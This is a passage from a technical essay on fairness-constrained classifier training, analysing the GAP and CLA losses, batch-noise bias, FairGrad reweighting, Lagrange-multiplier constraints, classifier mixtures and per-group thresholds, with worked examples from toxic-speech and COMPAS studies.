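Developers should also avoid the weights printed in the 2025 paper's appendix. Like the 2022 preprint's Class Balanced Accuracy, they produce a value that grows with the size of the group. On the full tweet dataset, they multiply the average class losses by about 292 for African American English and 2,915 for Standard American English. With the weights as printed, the penalty would vanish when the average loss on African American English was about ten times that on Standard American English. The weights in the scikit-learn library, which the paper also cites, avoid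 this problem because they make a group's loss the plain average of its two class losses.

For more than two groups, the 2024 preprint adds up the squared differences over all pairs:

GAP = Σ L_g + λ Σ (L_i − L_j)², with the second sum over all pairs of groups

Seven groups make 21 pairs. For G groups, the sum over pairs equals G² times the variance of the group losses, so at λ = 1 the penalty is 49 times the variance with seven groups and four times the variance with two. Dividing the penalty by G² makes values of λ comparable across different numbers of groups. The same variance term appears in risk extrapolation, an older method that trains on several data sources and penalises differences in loss between them, in the hope that the model will work on new sources.

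### A group weight that changes during training

The gradient shows what the penalty does. Write D for L₁ − L₀. The gradient of λD² is 2λD times the gradient of D, which is the first group's gradient minus the second's. Adding the gradient of L₁ + L₀ gives

gradient = (1 + 2λD) × gradient of L₁ + (1 − 2λD) × gradient of L₀

Training with the GAP loss is equivalent to ordinary training with a weight on each group that changes as the group losses change. The group with the higher loss gets more weight, and the two weights always add up to 2. When the losses are equal, both weights are 1.

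A toy model with one parameter, θ, shows where the weights end up. Let group 1's loss be 0.5 + (θ − 1)² and group 0's be 0.3 + θ². Group 1 is harder to predict, and its loss is lowest at θ = 1, while group 0's is lowest at θ = 0. The table gives the result of training to convergence for several values of λ.

| λ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 0 | Difference | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
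| 0 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.200 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.621 | 0.067 | 1.13 and 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.010 | 1.19 and 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.660 | 0.659 | 0.001 | 1.20 and 0.80 |

The difference is 0.2 / (1 + 2λ), so it shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. The weights approach 1.2 and 0.8. A developer who already knew these values could use them as fixed group weights and get equal losses without a penalty, so the penalty is a way of finding them. A large λ makes the search harder because gradient descent in this model is stable only with a step size below 2 / (4 + 8λ), which is 0.5 without a penalty, 0.024 at λ = 10 and 0.0025 at λ = 100.

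The weight on the better-served group turns negative once 2λD exceeds 1. With losses of 0.9 and 0.3 and λ = 1, D is 0.6 and the weights are 2.2 and −0.2. Gradient descent then raises the better-served group's loss. (Whether this levelling down is ever acceptable is covered later.) If the overall loss is an average over all cases instead of a sum over groups, each group's starting weight is its share of the data, so the better-served group's weight turns negative at a smaller D. At λ = 1, a better-served group that makes up 10% of cases has a negative weight once D exceeds 0.05.

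A negative weight early in training may do no lasting harm, because it becomes positive again as the difference closes. A weight that is still negative at the end of training is a bad sign, because the two weighted gradients then cancel, which is possible only if the gradients themselves point the same way. A small step could therefore lower both groups' losses, but the penalty prevents it because the better group's loss would fall faster, widening the difference.

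*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025), a method for groups defined by combinations of attributes such as race and sex, uses a theorem from 2000 that applies here. According to the theorem, no small step improves every objective at once if and only if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with no negative weights, is zero. If the objectives are the two group losses, a GAP classifier that settles with a negative weight on one group fails this condition, so a small step could still lower both losses. Anyone using the loss can check for a negative weight by computing 2λD after training. With G groups, the weight on group i is 1 + 2λG × (L_i − average group loss), so with seven groups and λ = 1 it is negative for any group whose loss is more than about 0.07 below the average.

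### The CLA loss

The main rival in the GAP experiments is CLA, which Shen and colleagues proposed in 2022. It compares groups within each class:

CLA = L + λ Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|, summed over every class y and group g

Here L is the overall cross-entropy, L(y) the average loss on class y, and L(y, g) the average loss on cases of class y in group g. Gupta and colleagues describe the penalty as balancing false negative rates. Their printed formula sums over both classes, so it also penalises differences on the negative cases, where false positives arise.

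The COMPAS pattern shows how the GAP and CLA penalties differ. Suppose two groups of equal size each contain as many positives as negatives. Group A has an average loss of 0.8 on negatives and 0.2 on positives, and group B has the reverse. Each group's overall loss is 0.5, so the GAP penalty is zero. Within each class the average loss is 0.5 and both groups are 0.3 away from it, so the four terms of the CLA penalty add up to 1.2. Of the two, only CLA penalises the difference in the kind of error.

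If the CLA penalty is zero, each class's loss is the same in both groups. The average of the two class losses is then also the same, so the class-weighted GAP penalty is zero. The converse does not hold. Similarly, equalized odds implies equal balanced accuracy across groups, but not the other way round.

CLA also penalises the absolute value of the loss difference, which has a kink at zero, while GAP penalises its square. With a large enough λ, the absolute penalty can eliminate the difference, which the squared penalty cannot, but the difference tends to jump back and forth around zero instead of settling. Gupta and colleagues consider GAP's smoothness an advantage.

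### Noise from small batches

So far L₁ and L₀ have been the losses on all the training data. In practice each step estimates them from a small batch, and squaring a noisy estimate makes it too large on average. If the batch contains n₁ and n₀ cases from the two groups, and the losses of individual cases have variances s₁² and s₀², then

expected penalty = λ × (D² + s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

The last two terms remain even when the groups' true losses are identical. In a batch of 32 tweets, 12 of them in African American English, where individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, these terms add up to 0.03 + 0.018 = 0.048. If the true difference is 0.1, its square is 0.01, so more than four fifths of the average penalty comes from sampling noise.

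Class weights within the group can make this much worse. Only 302 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English are labelled "not toxic", so scikit-learn's weights are about 15 for those and 0.52 for the rest. Even if every toxic tweet had a loss of 0.3 and every non-toxic tweet a loss of 1.0, the weighted loss of 12 random tweets would have a variance of 0.59. Two thirds of such batches contain only toxic tweets and greatly underestimate the group's loss, while the rest greatly overestimate it.

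Sampling noise biases training because it adds terms to the penalty that training can lower. These terms fall when the losses within each group become more uniform, which can happen if the classifier becomes less confident about everything. They also affect the smallest group most. If a group makes up 2% of the data, 52% of batches of 32 contain no member of it, and the code has to skip the penalty for those batches to avoid dividing by zero.

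Larger batches reduce the bias, and so does drawing equal numbers from each group, which doesn't distort the loss because GAP averages within groups. The bias arises because the same cases are used to estimate both D and its gradient. A more complete fix is therefore to take D from a running average over earlier batches, treat the gradient weights 1 + 2λD and 1 − 2λD as constants, and use the current batch only for the two group gradients. Splitting each batch in half, with one half for D and the other for the gradients, removes the bias exactly but leaves fewer cases for each.

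### Does equal loss mean equal accuracy?

Gupta and colleagues wrongly claim that GAP "has a one-to-one correspondence to AD", their abbreviation for the accuracy difference, and that optimising it avoids any divergence between the training loss and the measure of interest. These claims imply that GAP has no surrogate error, which is easy to disprove.

In the table, each group has ten cases, and the classifier is right about a case when it gives the true class a probability above 0.5.

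| Group | Probability given to the true class | Average cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten cases at 0.6 | 0.511 | 100% |
| B | eight at 0.9, two at 0.1185 | 0.511 | 80% |
| C | eight at 0.99, two at 0.3 | 0.249 | 80% |
| D | ten cases at 0.9 | 0.105 | 100% |

Groups A and B have the same loss, so the penalty is zero, yet their accuracies differ by 20 points. Groups A and D are equally accurate, but the penalty is 0.16, so training would change a classifier that already meets accuracy parity. The worst pair is A and C, because A is more accurate but has the higher loss. At λ = 1, the GAP loss therefore gives A a weight of 1.52 and C a weight of 0.48.

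A network that can distinguish the groups could even reduce the penalty to nearly zero without changing any of its decisions. Suppose it classifies 90% of one group correctly, always giving its chosen label a probability of 0.9, and 80% of the other correctly, always with a probability of 0.8. The losses are 0.325 and 0.500. If it lowers its confidence in the first group from 0.9 to 0.64, both losses are about 0.50, but the accuracy difference is still ten percentage points.

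The derivation in the paper's Appendix A goes wrong in its last sentence, which replaces "losses" with "accuracy". The earlier steps write cross-entropy twice, scale the two copies to get a class-weighted loss, compute that loss for each group, and square the difference. They support the conclusion that the penalty is smallest when the two groups' weighted losses match, but none of them involves a threshold or a count of correct predictions. The paper says that cross-entropy and accuracy do not have a strict one-to-one correspondence, and taking the difference of two cross-entropy losses can't create one.

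The 2024 preprint makes the same mistake in a remark about its code. It says that TensorFlow's cross-entropy function gives the same value for 1 error in 5 cases as for 3 errors in 15. The error rates are equal, but the cross-entropy values can differ because they depend on how wrong each prediction is.

Gupta and colleagues also incorrectly say that GAP lies between 0 and 1. The square rules out negative values, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.05 throughout one group and 0.9 throughout the other, the losses are 3.00 and 0.11, and the squared difference is 8.4.

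When two groups have equal losses, the limit on how far their accuracies can differ depends on how low those losses are. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, every wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), so a group's error rate is at most its unweighted loss divided by 0.693. Two groups with a loss of 0.3 could differ in accuracy by up to 43 percentage points, and two groups with a loss of 0.1 by up to 14. Minimising the overall loss in the formula lowers this bound. The penalty helps only by reducing the loss of the group with the higher loss.

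A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. If the classifier's probabilities are spread similarly in both groups, the group with the higher loss is also the less accurate one, and closing one difference tends to close the other. That is plausible for one classifier applied to two dialects of the same language, but it is an empirical question, which a developer can check in a few minutes by printing the differences in loss and accuracy.

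### Results on toxic speech

On the evidence so far, the correlation holds well enough for GAP to work on toxic speech. Gupta and colleagues tested it on the Twitter data, grouped by dialect, and on about 89,500 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset that mention men or women, grouped by the gender mentioned. They trained only the final classification layer on top of BERT, five times from different random starting points. They compared GAP with CLA and with a 2020 adversarial loss designed to equalise false positive rates, in which a second network is trained to predict the group and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail.

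| Loss | Tweets: overall accuracy | Tweets: difference | Comments: overall accuracy | Comments: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.84% | 5.88 | 84.68% | 3.88 |
| GAP | 87.32% | 0.09 | 84.38% | 0.28 |
| CLA | 87.57% | 0.95 | 84.43% | 1.82 |
| Adversarial | 86.27% | 2.36 | 83.61% | 1.26 |

GAP nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between groups on both datasets, but it lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points on the tweets and 0.3 on the comments. On the tweets, accuracy for African American English rose from 84.5% to 87.3%, and accuracy for Standard American English fell from 90.4% to 87.4%.

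The near-zero figures should be read with some caution. The test set was a random tenth of the tweets, so it should contain roughly 900 in African American English and 1,580 in Standard American English. On a sample that small, even a classifier with exactly equal accuracy on all possible tweets would typically show a difference of a percentage point or more. The reported difference of 0.09 over five runs, with a spread that rounds to zero, is smaller than the effect of a single tweet in the smaller group. One possible explanation is that the researchers tuned λ on the test tweets. They write that one tunes λ until the performance is as desired, and they describe a training set and a test set but no separate set for tuning. The reported overall accuracies also fit a test set with 26% of tweets in African American English, not the 36% in the dataset.

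Even a poor classifier can have high accuracy on the comments, because only about 14% of them are toxic. If the test comments have the same mix, a program that calls every comment harmless is right 85.7% of the time overall, with a difference of 1.3 points between the groups. Its overall accuracy is higher than that of all four classifiers in the table, and only GAP has a clearly smaller difference. The paper also reports F1, a score that combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positives that the classifier finds. As the penalty came to dominate training, F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on the comments and from 0.71 to 0.66 on the tweets. On the comments especially, performance fell by more than the 0.3-point loss of accuracy suggests.

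Although the 2025 paper describes three architectures, its tables compare the fairness losses only for BERT. Results for the other two, a convolutional and a recurrent network, are in the 2022 preprint, where Kovatchev and colleagues used the Class Balanced Accuracy version of the penalty on the same tweets and held out a fifth of them for testing. The accuracy difference between groups fell from 5.9 points to 0.35 for the convolutional network, from 5.75 to 0.34 for the recurrent one, and from 6.1 to 0.09 for BERT, whose overall accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. The unpenalised BERT in the 2025 paper was less accurate than 91.5% on the same dataset, so other details of training seem to affect accuracy more than the penalty does.

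The 2022 preprint also reports false positive rates, which the loss does not target. On the test tweets, BERT's rate fell from 13.3% to 8.8% for African American English and rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for Standard American English. The change is encouraging, and the same pattern appears in the training data. But the test set has only about 60 harmless African American English tweets (a fifth of 302), so the improvement for that group amounts to about three tweets.

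With more groups, the penalties reduce the differences substantially but still fall well short of parity. Gupta and colleagues compared seven groups on target-group detection and found that the largest difference between any two was 21.9 points without a penalty, 11.4 with CLA and 5.5 with GAP.

### Results on COMPAS

Lee and Sayer found training on COMPAS volatile, and so suggested that the method may need more data. They ran many trials to get the confusion matrices they show, so those matrices are a poor guide to a typical run's results.

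The noise formula probably explains the volatility. Accuracy was already similar for black and white defendants, so the true difference in loss was probably small, say 0.02. Re-offending is hard to predict, and a classifier that is right about two thirds of the time has individual losses with a standard deviation of around 0.3. In a batch with 19 black and 13 white defendants, the measured difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across batches, five times the true value. With λ = 10, one group would get a negative weight in roughly two out of three batches, and which group would be close to random, so penalising such a small difference would mainly add noise to the training.

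### Choosing the penalty weight

Gupta and colleagues note that the penalty weight λ can be any positive number and that no simple rule relates it to the resulting fairness. This is partly because the loss and the penalty differ in scale. The overall loss is often around 0.5, while a loss difference of 0.1 gives a squared penalty of only 0.01, so λ = 1 has little effect. Mondal and colleagues address differences in scale between objectives by dividing each objective's gradient by the largest loss of any training case under that objective. This correction is rough because one badly misclassified case can determine the divisor.

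For GAP, the group weights give a more natural scale for λ. A developer can train once without a penalty, measure the loss difference D, and start with λ = 0.1 / D, which initially gives the groups weights of 1.2 and 0.8. With D = 0.1, that is λ = 1. The developer can then raise λ by a factor of two or three at a time, since the remaining loss difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ once λ is large. It is sensible to stop when 2λD at the end of training approaches 1, or when the results start to vary widely between random starting points.

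Gupta and colleagues replace λ with a setting α between 0 and 1, and minimise α times the overall loss plus 1 − α times the penalty. They say α can be strictly interpreted as a linear trade-off if the two terms are on the same scale, but cross-entropy and a squared difference aren't. The new setting is equivalent to the old one, with λ = (1 − α)/α. The table gives their results on the tweets.

| α | λ | GAP: difference | GAP: accuracy | CLA: difference | CLA: accuracy |
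|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.9 | 88.9% | 5.9 | 88.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 4.2 | 88.5% | 5.0 | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 3.7 | 88.3% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.2 | 87.7% | 2.4 | 87.9% |
| 0 | penalty only | 0.1 | 87.3% | 0.9 | 87.6% |

They conclude that GAP gives the best trade-off at each value of α, but this compares settings rather than losses. At the same accuracy difference, GAP and CLA have almost the same overall accuracy. With a difference of 2.4 points, for example, CLA reaches 87.9% and interpolating between GAP's rows gives 88.0%, a gap well within the spread between runs. The same is true on the comments. GAP got further along the curve than CLA, but CLA might have got there too with its own, larger λ. The adversarial loss is clearly worse on both datasets.

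The 87.3% accuracy in the last row is surprising, because at α = 0 the overall loss drops out. For GAP, that leaves only the squared difference between group losses, which a classifier could reduce to zero by giving every tweet a probability of 0.5. The starting weights may explain the result. In the 2022 preprint, training began from the weights that maximised overall accuracy, and if the 2025 experiments did the same, a small change to the weights would have been enough to close the difference. With random starting weights, α = 0 would be a bad choice.

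To avoid retraining for every setting, both papers use a hypernetwork called SUHNPF, which is a network that generates the weights of another. It learns the Pareto front, the set of classifiers for which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. The user then picks a value of α and extracts the matching classifier. The 2022 preprint describes the mathematical conditions SUHNPF checks as guaranteeing optimality. For neural networks, such conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a point that meets them may not be the best available. On the held-out tweets, the trade-off closely followed the training curve.

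Gupta and colleagues report that one BERT run takes about 100 minutes. Five settings of α would take 500 minutes separately and 260 with the hypernetwork, which takes 60 minutes longer to train than a single run and then 20 minutes for each setting. By these figures, the hypernetwork saves time from the third setting on. However, because the language layers are frozen in their set-up, another method needs less computation. A developer can run each tweet through BERT once, store the 768 output numbers, and train the small final layer on them for as many values of λ as needed. The hypernetwork is more attractive when training changes the whole network, but it then has to generate 110 million weights, which these experiments did not test.

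Texas McCombs' *To Spot Toxic Speech Online, Try AI*, a summary from the university's business school, reports that the method did up to 1.5% better on fairness than the next-best approaches. That figure matches GAP's lead over CLA on the comments, but the adversarial loss came second there, about one point behind GAP. In the summary, Maria De-Arteaga, one of the researchers, cautions that GAP is not a one-size-fits-all solution.

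Candidate classifiers, however they were produced, should be chosen by each group's accuracy on held-out data. The value of the penalty is a poor guide because batch noise inflates it, and it can be zero even when the groups' accuracies differ by 20 points.

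## Using the measured accuracy to set weights, constraints and thresholds

Gradient descent cannot use the count of correct predictions, but the count takes little extra computation because every training step already computes the predictions. A developer can use it to set a few numbers that affect training, such as the weight on each group or the penalty for violating a constraint, or to set the thresholds afterwards. Gradient descent still updates the classifier's parameters using a smooth loss.

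### Raising the weight of the less accurate group

Group reweighting repeats a short loop. After each batch, the program counts each group's errors, raises the weight of the group with the higher error rate, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, give a version that covers accuracy parity. For each group k it computes

F_k = overall error rate − error rate of group k

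which is positive for a group that does better than average. It keeps a running total λ_k for each group, starting at zero, and updates it after every batch:

λ_k ← λ_k + 0.01 × F_k

The rate of 0.01 is their rule of thumb for standardised data. The overall error rate is the average of the group error rates weighted by each group's share p of the data. F_k therefore contains its own group's error rate multiplied by the constant p_k − 1, and every other group's error rate multiplied by that group's share. Collecting the terms gives the weight on each group's average cross-entropy:

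w_k = p_k × (1 + sum of all λ) − λ_k

The weights always add up to 1. The table shows one worked step for the toxic-speech classifier of Gupta and colleagues, using its error rate on each of the two dialects and each dialect's share of the tweets.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Share p | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Error rate | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| F (overall error rate is 0.117) | −0.038 | 0.021 |
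| λ after one step | −0.00038 | 0.00021 |
| Weight before the step | 0.3600 | 0.6400 |
| Weight after the step | 0.3603 | 0.6397 |

One step changes the weights by only 0.0003, but training on these tweets in batches of 32 takes about 700 steps per epoch. If the gap stayed at 5.9 points, the weight on African American English would reach 0.58 after one epoch. Once the gap closes, the weight keeps its value. The group weights in the GAP loss instead depend on the current loss difference and return to equality as that difference shrinks, so some difference always remains.

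Small batches make the count very noisy. With 12 tweets in one dialect and 20 in the other, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 12 points and the wrong sign in about a third of batches. FairGrad adds up the gaps without squaring them, so these errors mostly cancel over hundreds of steps, whereas they inflate the squared penalty in the GAP loss. Maheshwari and Perrot tried batch sizes from 8 to 2,048 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with equalized odds as the target. Every batch size produced a fair classifier, and results varied slightly less between runs with larger batches.

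A network that can fit its whole training set causes a bigger problem. Its training accuracy reaches 100% in every group, so the measured gap is zero and the weights stop changing, however large the gap is on new cases. Counting errors on held-out cases avoids this, but those cases cannot then be used for the final test. Class weights also lose much of their effect in such networks, and group weights probably do too.

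Across ten datasets and several fairness criteria, Maheshwari and Perrot found no method that was always best. FairGrad usually came closest to equality, particularly for accuracy parity, and lost no more than two points of accuracy in most cases and four at worst. Those losses partly reflect their selection rule, which took the fairest classifier within three points of the best validation accuracy. They report the average distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. For two groups, this is half the difference between the groups' rates, so the 0.020 reported for the unconstrained classifier on CelebA is a gap of about four points.

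Unlike many reweighting methods, FairGrad allows negative weights, and Maheshwari and Perrot prove that accuracy parity sometimes requires them. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10% and 15% in two groups, while the best classifier with equal error rates has 17% in both. For any positive weights that add up to 1, the weighted error of the unequal classifier is at most 15%, so minimizing weighted error never selects the equal one. The equal classifier can have the lower weighted error only if the group with the 10% error rate gets a negative weight, which rewards errors on that group.

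This method depends on the measured errors. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, instead constrain the training weights directly, for example by requiring similar total weight on the positive cases of each group. They state that constraining the weights guarantees nothing about the fairness of the resulting classifier.

### Putting a price on unequal accuracy

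FairGrad's running totals are an example of Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for minimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a developer wants the lowest loss for which one group's accuracy exceeds the other's by at most ε. A multiplier λ acts as a price on each unit of violation, and training minimises

loss + λ × (accuracy difference − ε)

After each step, the program changes the price by a step size η:

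λ ← max(0, λ + η × (accuracy difference − ε))

With ε = 0.02 and η = 5, a difference of 0.06 raises λ by 0.2, and a difference of 0.01 lowers it by 0.05. A second multiplier covers the case where the other group has the higher accuracy.

Updating a constraint's multiplier requires only the value of the accuracy difference, but updating the classifier's parameters requires the gradient of that difference. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses two versions of each constraint. Its "proxy-Lagrangian" method updates the parameters using a surrogate such as the hinge, and the multipliers using the true difference, computed by counting errors. A surrogate that overstates the difference then does less harm, because the multiplier falls once the true difference is within the limit. If the surrogate understates the difference, the multiplier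 keeps rising until the true difference is within the limit.

Rivas and Frank (2026) show the problem with omitting this separation. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, they trained income classifiers on the Adult census data under a limit on the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, and updated the multiplier using that same smooth quantity. They trained and tested on inputs altered to mislead the classifier, but the issue is the same for ordinary inputs.

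| Limit on squared difference | Difference in average probability it allows | Measured difference in positive predictions: logistic regression | Measured difference: small network | Balanced accuracy: logistic regression | Balanced accuracy: small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 15.8 points | 15.4 | 14.8 | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| 0.005 | 7.1 points | 0.3 | 2.9 | 59.0% | 67.0% |

With the loose limit, the difference between groups was about as large as the limit appeared to allow. The tight limit made the difference much smaller but greatly reduced balanced accuracy. Rivas and Frank note that their limit on probabilities does not formally bound the difference after thresholding. A multiplier updated from the difference counted after thresholding would have decreased when that difference was 7.1 points.

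Lowering the surrogate must still lower the measured difference in accuracy between groups, or the multiplier will keep growing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend watching for this growth, since it often means that the classifier cannot satisfy the constraint.

### Why the answer can be a mixture of classifiers

Even when each group's accuracy is measured exactly, the Lagrange multiplier on the equal-accuracy constraint may never converge. Suppose training can reach only three classifiers, and groups A and B are the same size.

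| Classifier | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall error | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 95% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Favours B | 80% | 90% | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Even | 86% | 86% | 0.14 | 0 |

With a multiplier λ on the signed difference, the totals are 0.10 + 0.10λ for "Favours A", 0.15 − 0.10λ for "Favours B" and 0.14 for "Even". When λ is below 0.25, "Favours A" has the lowest total, and its positive difference raises λ. When λ is above 0.25, "Favours B" has the lowest total, and its negative difference lowers λ. The multiplier therefore hovers around 0.25 while the classifier switches between these two, and "Even" doesn't have the lowest total at any value of λ.

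A mixture that picks "Favours A" or "Favours B" with equal probability for each case solves this. It gives both groups an expected accuracy of 87.5%, higher than "Even" achieves. Cotter and colleagues prove that with m constraints, a mixture of at most m + 1 classifiers is enough to come close to the best solution. Accuracy parity between two groups takes two constraints, one in each direction, so three classifiers are enough. Their guarantee assumes that training can find the best classifier for given constraint weights, but in practice they use stochastic gradient descent, which may not find it. They also test single classifiers, which come without guarantees.

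Adding a squared penalty, (c/2) × difference², on the accuracy difference between groups can remove the need for random decisions, which few developers want to deploy. At λ = 0.25, "Favours A" and "Favours B" then both total 0.125 + 0.005c, while "Even" stays at 0.14. "Even" therefore has the lowest total for any c above 3, and λ stays the same because the difference for "Even" is zero.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, accept the mixture and build it out of ordinary training runs. Each round has three steps:

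1. Convert the current prices into a cost for each possible decision on each training case.
2. Train a classifier to minimise the total cost, using any learning method that accepts weighted cases.
3. Count how far the classifier violates each constraint, and raise the prices on the violated constraints by multiplication rather than addition.

The rounds stop when neither new constraint multipliers nor a new classifier would change the total by more than a chosen margin. The final system picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds. For accuracy parity, the method weights groups the same way as FairGrad. When a group's weight is negative, the method makes it positive and reverses the group's labels, which trains the learner to misclassify that group.

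Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that their method reaches the lowest training error of any mixture that meets the constraints, up to that margin, provided step 2 minimises the weighted count of errors itself. Most learning methods minimise cross-entropy or a similar loss instead, so step 2 usually still relies on a surrogate.

Storing every intermediate classifier is also impractical for large networks. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, therefore prefers the grid-search version, which trains one classifier for each of several fixed settings of the constraints' penalty weights and keeps the best. Cotter and colleagues mention that Agarwal and colleagues found these single classifiers generally as good on test data as the mixtures. But the number of training runs grows quickly as constraints are added. With ten values for each penalty weight, two weights require 100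 runs and six require a million.

### Accuracy parity on separate devices

*Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) applies a constraint to accuracy itself. In federated learning, a central server trains a classifier on data that stay on users' devices. In this paper, each device sends its contribution to the gradients and, for each group, its numbers of cases and correct predictions. A cryptographic method lets the server see only the totals.

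The researchers adapted the modified method of differential multipliers, a technique from 1987. For each group, the violation is the distance between its accuracy and the overall accuracy beyond a tolerance, or zero if the group is within the tolerance. The server adds a multiple of the violation to the multiplier, and the push on the parameters is

(λ + c × violation) × slope of a smooth version of the violation

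The GAP loss uses only the current difference, and FairGrad uses only the running total. This method uses both, which is the same remedy as the squared term in the three-classifier example.

They tested it on handwritten digits in three groups: black pen on white paper, blue pen on white paper, and white chalk on a blackboard. The tolerance was 4 points.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Largest gap between a group and the overall accuracy |
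|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.0% | 13.4 points |
| With the constraint | 95.0% | 4.7 points |
| With privacy noise | 80.7% | 40.9 points |
| With privacy noise and the constraint | 9.3% | 1.5 points |

Without noise, the constraint removed about two thirds of the accuracy gap and lowered accuracy by one point, though the remaining gap slightly exceeded the tolerance. The noise added to stop anyone from inferring an individual's data was too strong with so few users. It often reversed the sign of the constraint's gradient, and the classifier ended up less accurate than random guessing among ten digits, with nearly equal accuracy across groups. In a hypothetical setting with 1,000 times as many users and larger training rounds, the constraint roughly halved the gap, from 15.3 to 7.3 points, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.7%.

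Each of these gaps is the difference between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, as in the constraints of FairGrad and of Agarwal and colleagues, so two groups can differ by more than the tolerance. With two groups, the smaller group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy by the difference between the groups multiplied by the larger group's share. A tolerance of 2 points allows the groups to differ by up to 3.1 points when their shares are 36% and 64%, and by up to 4 points when their shares are equal. The entry on grid search in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, gives the same limit of twice the tolerance.

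### A set tolerance or a tuned penalty weight?

A tolerance is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. A limit of two percentage points on the accuracy gap means the same thing for every dataset and network, while the effect of λ = 3 is unknown until a model has been trained with it. Cotter and colleagues add that each constraint keeps its meaning when others are added, whereas penalty weights interact.

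Ramirez and colleagues compared the effort needed to tune a penalty weight and a multiplier. They required a two-class classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to it. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time.

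The comparison is somewhat biased towards the multiplier because the grid of weights was coarse. The whole jump from 54% to 75% happened between two neighbouring values, 1 and 2.15, and the paper acknowledges that a finer search might find a suitable weight between them. On the toxic tweets, however, the accuracy difference fell steadily as the GAP penalty grew, so a developer who wanted a difference of two points could have found the right weight in one or two runs.

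Ramirez and colleagues also show that for some non-convex problems no penalty weight gives the constrained solution, just as none selects "Even" in the three-classifier example. Their argument covers penalties proportional to the constrained quantity itself and exempts classical penalty methods, which penalise violations. The GAP loss is closer to the classical methods because it squares the distance from equality, but it still has the tuning problem.

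In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with several constrained algorithms on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They constrained differences in group loss rather than in accuracy, so their tolerances are in units of cross-entropy.

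With white and non-white residents of Oklahoma as the groups, the test error was 20.9% for plain training, 21.1% with a tuned fairness penalty and 22.3% with a constrained algorithm that the researchers judged among the best compromises. That algorithm reduced the measured departure from equalized odds from 0.155 to 0.108, while the penalty reduced it only to 0.141. Another algorithm met the loss constraint most closely but had a departure of 0.168, slightly worse than plain training. The table does not include the accuracy difference between the groups.

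With five groups defined by marital status in Virginia, plain training violated the constraint for three groups. Training with a penalty weight of 0.4 met every constraint on the training data but eventually violated one on the test data. It performed comparably to the constrained algorithms overall, but they were easier to tune because the penalty method's results depended heavily on its weight. The constrained algorithms also had settings to tune, but their results were much less sensitive to at least one of them.

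Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm that is guaranteed to converge when training neural networks under constraints estimated from random batches. Ramirez and colleagues warn that multipliers can oscillate, and that a constraint met in training can fail on new data. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences.

### A separate threshold for each group

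A developer can also choose a different threshold for each group on held-out data, without changing training. This method can use the number of correct predictions directly, because trying every threshold takes seconds.

For accuracy parity, changing a group's threshold can raise its accuracy only up to a limit. If a higher score means a higher chance of being positive, then by the slope formula for a single threshold, accuracy peaks at the score where half the cases are positive. Moving the threshold away from that score in either direction can only lower the group's accuracy.

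Suppose each group's best threshold gives 90% accuracy in group A and 84% in group B. B cannot go higher, so equal accuracy requires A to drop to 84% or lower. If A makes up 64% of the cases, lowering its accuracy to 84% reduces overall accuracy by 3.8 points and leaves the decisions about B unchanged.

The developer can choose which errors to add. Suppose half of group A's cases are positive, and its best threshold has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, for an accuracy of 90%. With bell-shaped scores, a lower threshold with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 30% triples the false positives and reduces accuracy to 84%. A higher threshold with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 2% gives the same accuracy but triples the false negatives instead.

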